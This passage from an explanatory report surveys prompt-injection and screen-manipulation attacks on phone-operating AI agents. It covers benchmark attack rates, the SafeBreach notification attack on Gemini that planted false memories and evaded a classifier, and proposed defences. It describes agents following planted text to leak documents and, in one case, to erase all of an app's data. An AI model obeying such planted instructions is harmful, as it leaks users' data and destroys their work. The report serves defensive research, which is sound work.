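| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 44.3% | 36 |
| MAI-UI | 40.4% | 53 |

The last two models specialize in operating screens and look safest, but they failed many tasks before reaching the planted text, and the remaining tasks were probably the easier ones. The rates also include attacks that an agent only partly carried out. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from late 2025, so newer models may do better.

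Warning the agent in its standing instructions not to trust content it found on the phone reduced attack success from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the reduction came from tasks the agents abandoned. With the warning, the number of times Qwen3.5 resisted the attack and finished the user's task rose only from 58 to 60, while the number of times it resisted but didn't finish rose from 2 to 20. An unfinished task is much better than a leaked document, but people may turn off a safeguard that often stops the agent from finishing their tasks.

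An earlier benchmark, *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a much lower figure. It tested seven agents on 58 live tasks and on screenshots of commercial apps, with more than 3,000 attack scenarios in all. Misleading text appeared only where an outsider could plausibly write it, such as in a post or a product description. In the live tasks, the agents followed simple text such as "Click here!" 9.8% of the time on average, and more elaborate text written by people 28.8% of the time. In one case, the user had asked the agent to delete a single recipe. The agent read misleading text saying the task was infeasible, concluded that the app was broken, went to Settings and erased all the app's data.

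The two studies measured different things, so their results don't show that agents became twice as easy to deceive in a year. Liu and colleagues counted a single wrong action, such as tapping the wrong item or stopping early, whereas MobileWorldSafety counts harmful results and leaves out runs in which the agent never reached the text. The older agents, most of which used GPT-4o or its smaller version, also completed only about a quarter of their tasks when not under attack, so they were unlikely to complete a harmful task such as emailing an attacker the right attachment.

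Chen and colleagues suspect that more capable agents are more dangerous when an attack reaches them, and Gemini 3 Pro's result fits this. But in the older study's screenshot tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was both the most accurate model under attack and the hardest to mislead.

### Notifications that reached Gemini

Gemini is the only shipped assistant among these cases. In June 2026, the security company SafeBreach reported that an attacker could manipulate it through a text message or notifications from messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. According to the company's report, *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), the method got past Google's earlier defences with a technique SafeBreach calls "Fake Context Alignment".

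On Android, Gemini can read notifications aloud and reply to them. An attack on this feature needed no malicious app on the phone, only a notification that Gemini treated as useful context (The Hacker News, 2026). The attacker could then fake a message from the user's boss, make the phone join a Zoom call, or plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory. False memories are particularly troublesome because they can affect conversations after the notification is gone.

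The attacker only needed a way to send a notification, not notification access. Restricted settings can't prevent this, because the message arrives through an app the user chose and Google's assistant is the app with notification access.

Google fixed the problem on its servers in November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* describes the fix as an improvement to Google's content classifier and reports that researchers found no sign of real attacks. A server update protects everyone quickly because it doesn't depend on phone makers. But SafeBreach's researchers had already used malicious calendar invitations against Gemini, and they found this new method after Google had strengthened its defences. Attackers may therefore find new wording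 that the improved classifier misses.

### Research agents and products

None of the studies tested Gemini's screen automation; SafeBreach attacked its notification feature. Zhang and colleagues left out assistants that come with the phone, such as Doubao and Samsung's Bixby, because these have different privileges and need a separate analysis.

The open-source agents have attracted interest outside research labs. The five that Zhang and colleagues tested had over 37,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by January 2026. But they run on a computer connected to the phone, so an assistant built into Android wouldn't have all their flaws. For example, it wouldn't need to leave screenshots for a computer to collect.

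MobileWorldSafety tested commercial models that companies also build into products, but it ran them on simulated phones and, in the main test, deliberately left out extra safety instructions. A finished product might pause before a payment or restrict the apps it uses, so the attack rates are weak evidence of how often Gemini would order the wrong thing. The underlying weaknesses are more likely to carry over to finished products, because any agent that works through the screen has to read text written by strangers and takes some time to decide where to tap.

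### What carries over from overlay attacks

Action rebinding resembles the overlay attacks on people because in both, the victim aims at one button and presses another. Attacks that use faint text are also similar, except that the attacker now hides the text from the person supervising the agent.

Developers can protect agents in ways that wouldn't work for people, because software needs only a fraction of a second to check which app is in front before each tap. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the app on the screen before and after each action, and capturing the screen again if the app has changed unexpectedly. To stop action rebinding, the check has to come just before the tap, because noticing the shopping app afterwards doesn't cancel the order. A very short gap would remain between the check and the tap, but the attacker would have to time the attack far more precisely than with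 a gap of several seconds.

An agent could also use the accessibility tree to request a click on a particular button, instead of tapping a position on the screen. The request should fail if the button has gone, whereas a tap goes to whatever is now at that position. But many apps don't respond properly to such requests.

Limiting an agent to a list of apps helps if Android enforces the list. The restricted agents that Qian and colleagues tested could still press a button in the wrong app, and tried to go back only afterwards. Computer Control can block touches outside the session, so the notes app shouldn't be able to redirect a tap to a shopping app that isn't on the list. Nobody seems to have published a test of this. The list doesn't protect against an email that contains instructions to forward other emails, because the agent needs the email app for the user's task.

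An agent that uses structured functions, such as those in AppFunctions, instead of the screen makes no taps that an attacker could redirect. But the text a function returns could still contain planted instructions. In MobileWorldSafety, planted instructions were least effective for every model when placed in replies from outside tools, though they sometimes worked.

*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that modifies Android itself for agents. The agent sees a placeholder instead of a card number or home address. A trusted part of the system fills in the real value after checking where it is going and asking the user if necessary. An agent that falls for a fake payment page therefore has no card number to type into it. The same agent also completed more of the 30 test tasks on the prototype than on ordinary Android (75.6% against 54.4%), partly because the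 prototype gave it structured functions to use. The evidence for the prototype's security comes from case studies, not from attacks like those in the benchmarks.

Checking the action is also more reliable than relying on the model to ask for confirmation. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who alters the model's input can keep it from asking. Gemini's pause before a purchase has the same weakness. Android or the shopping app could require the user's approval for every payment, regardless of how the model interprets the screen. This would protect the user's money even when an agent has followed a planted instruction. A check for the right app would miss that attack, because the tap lands exactly where the model chose.
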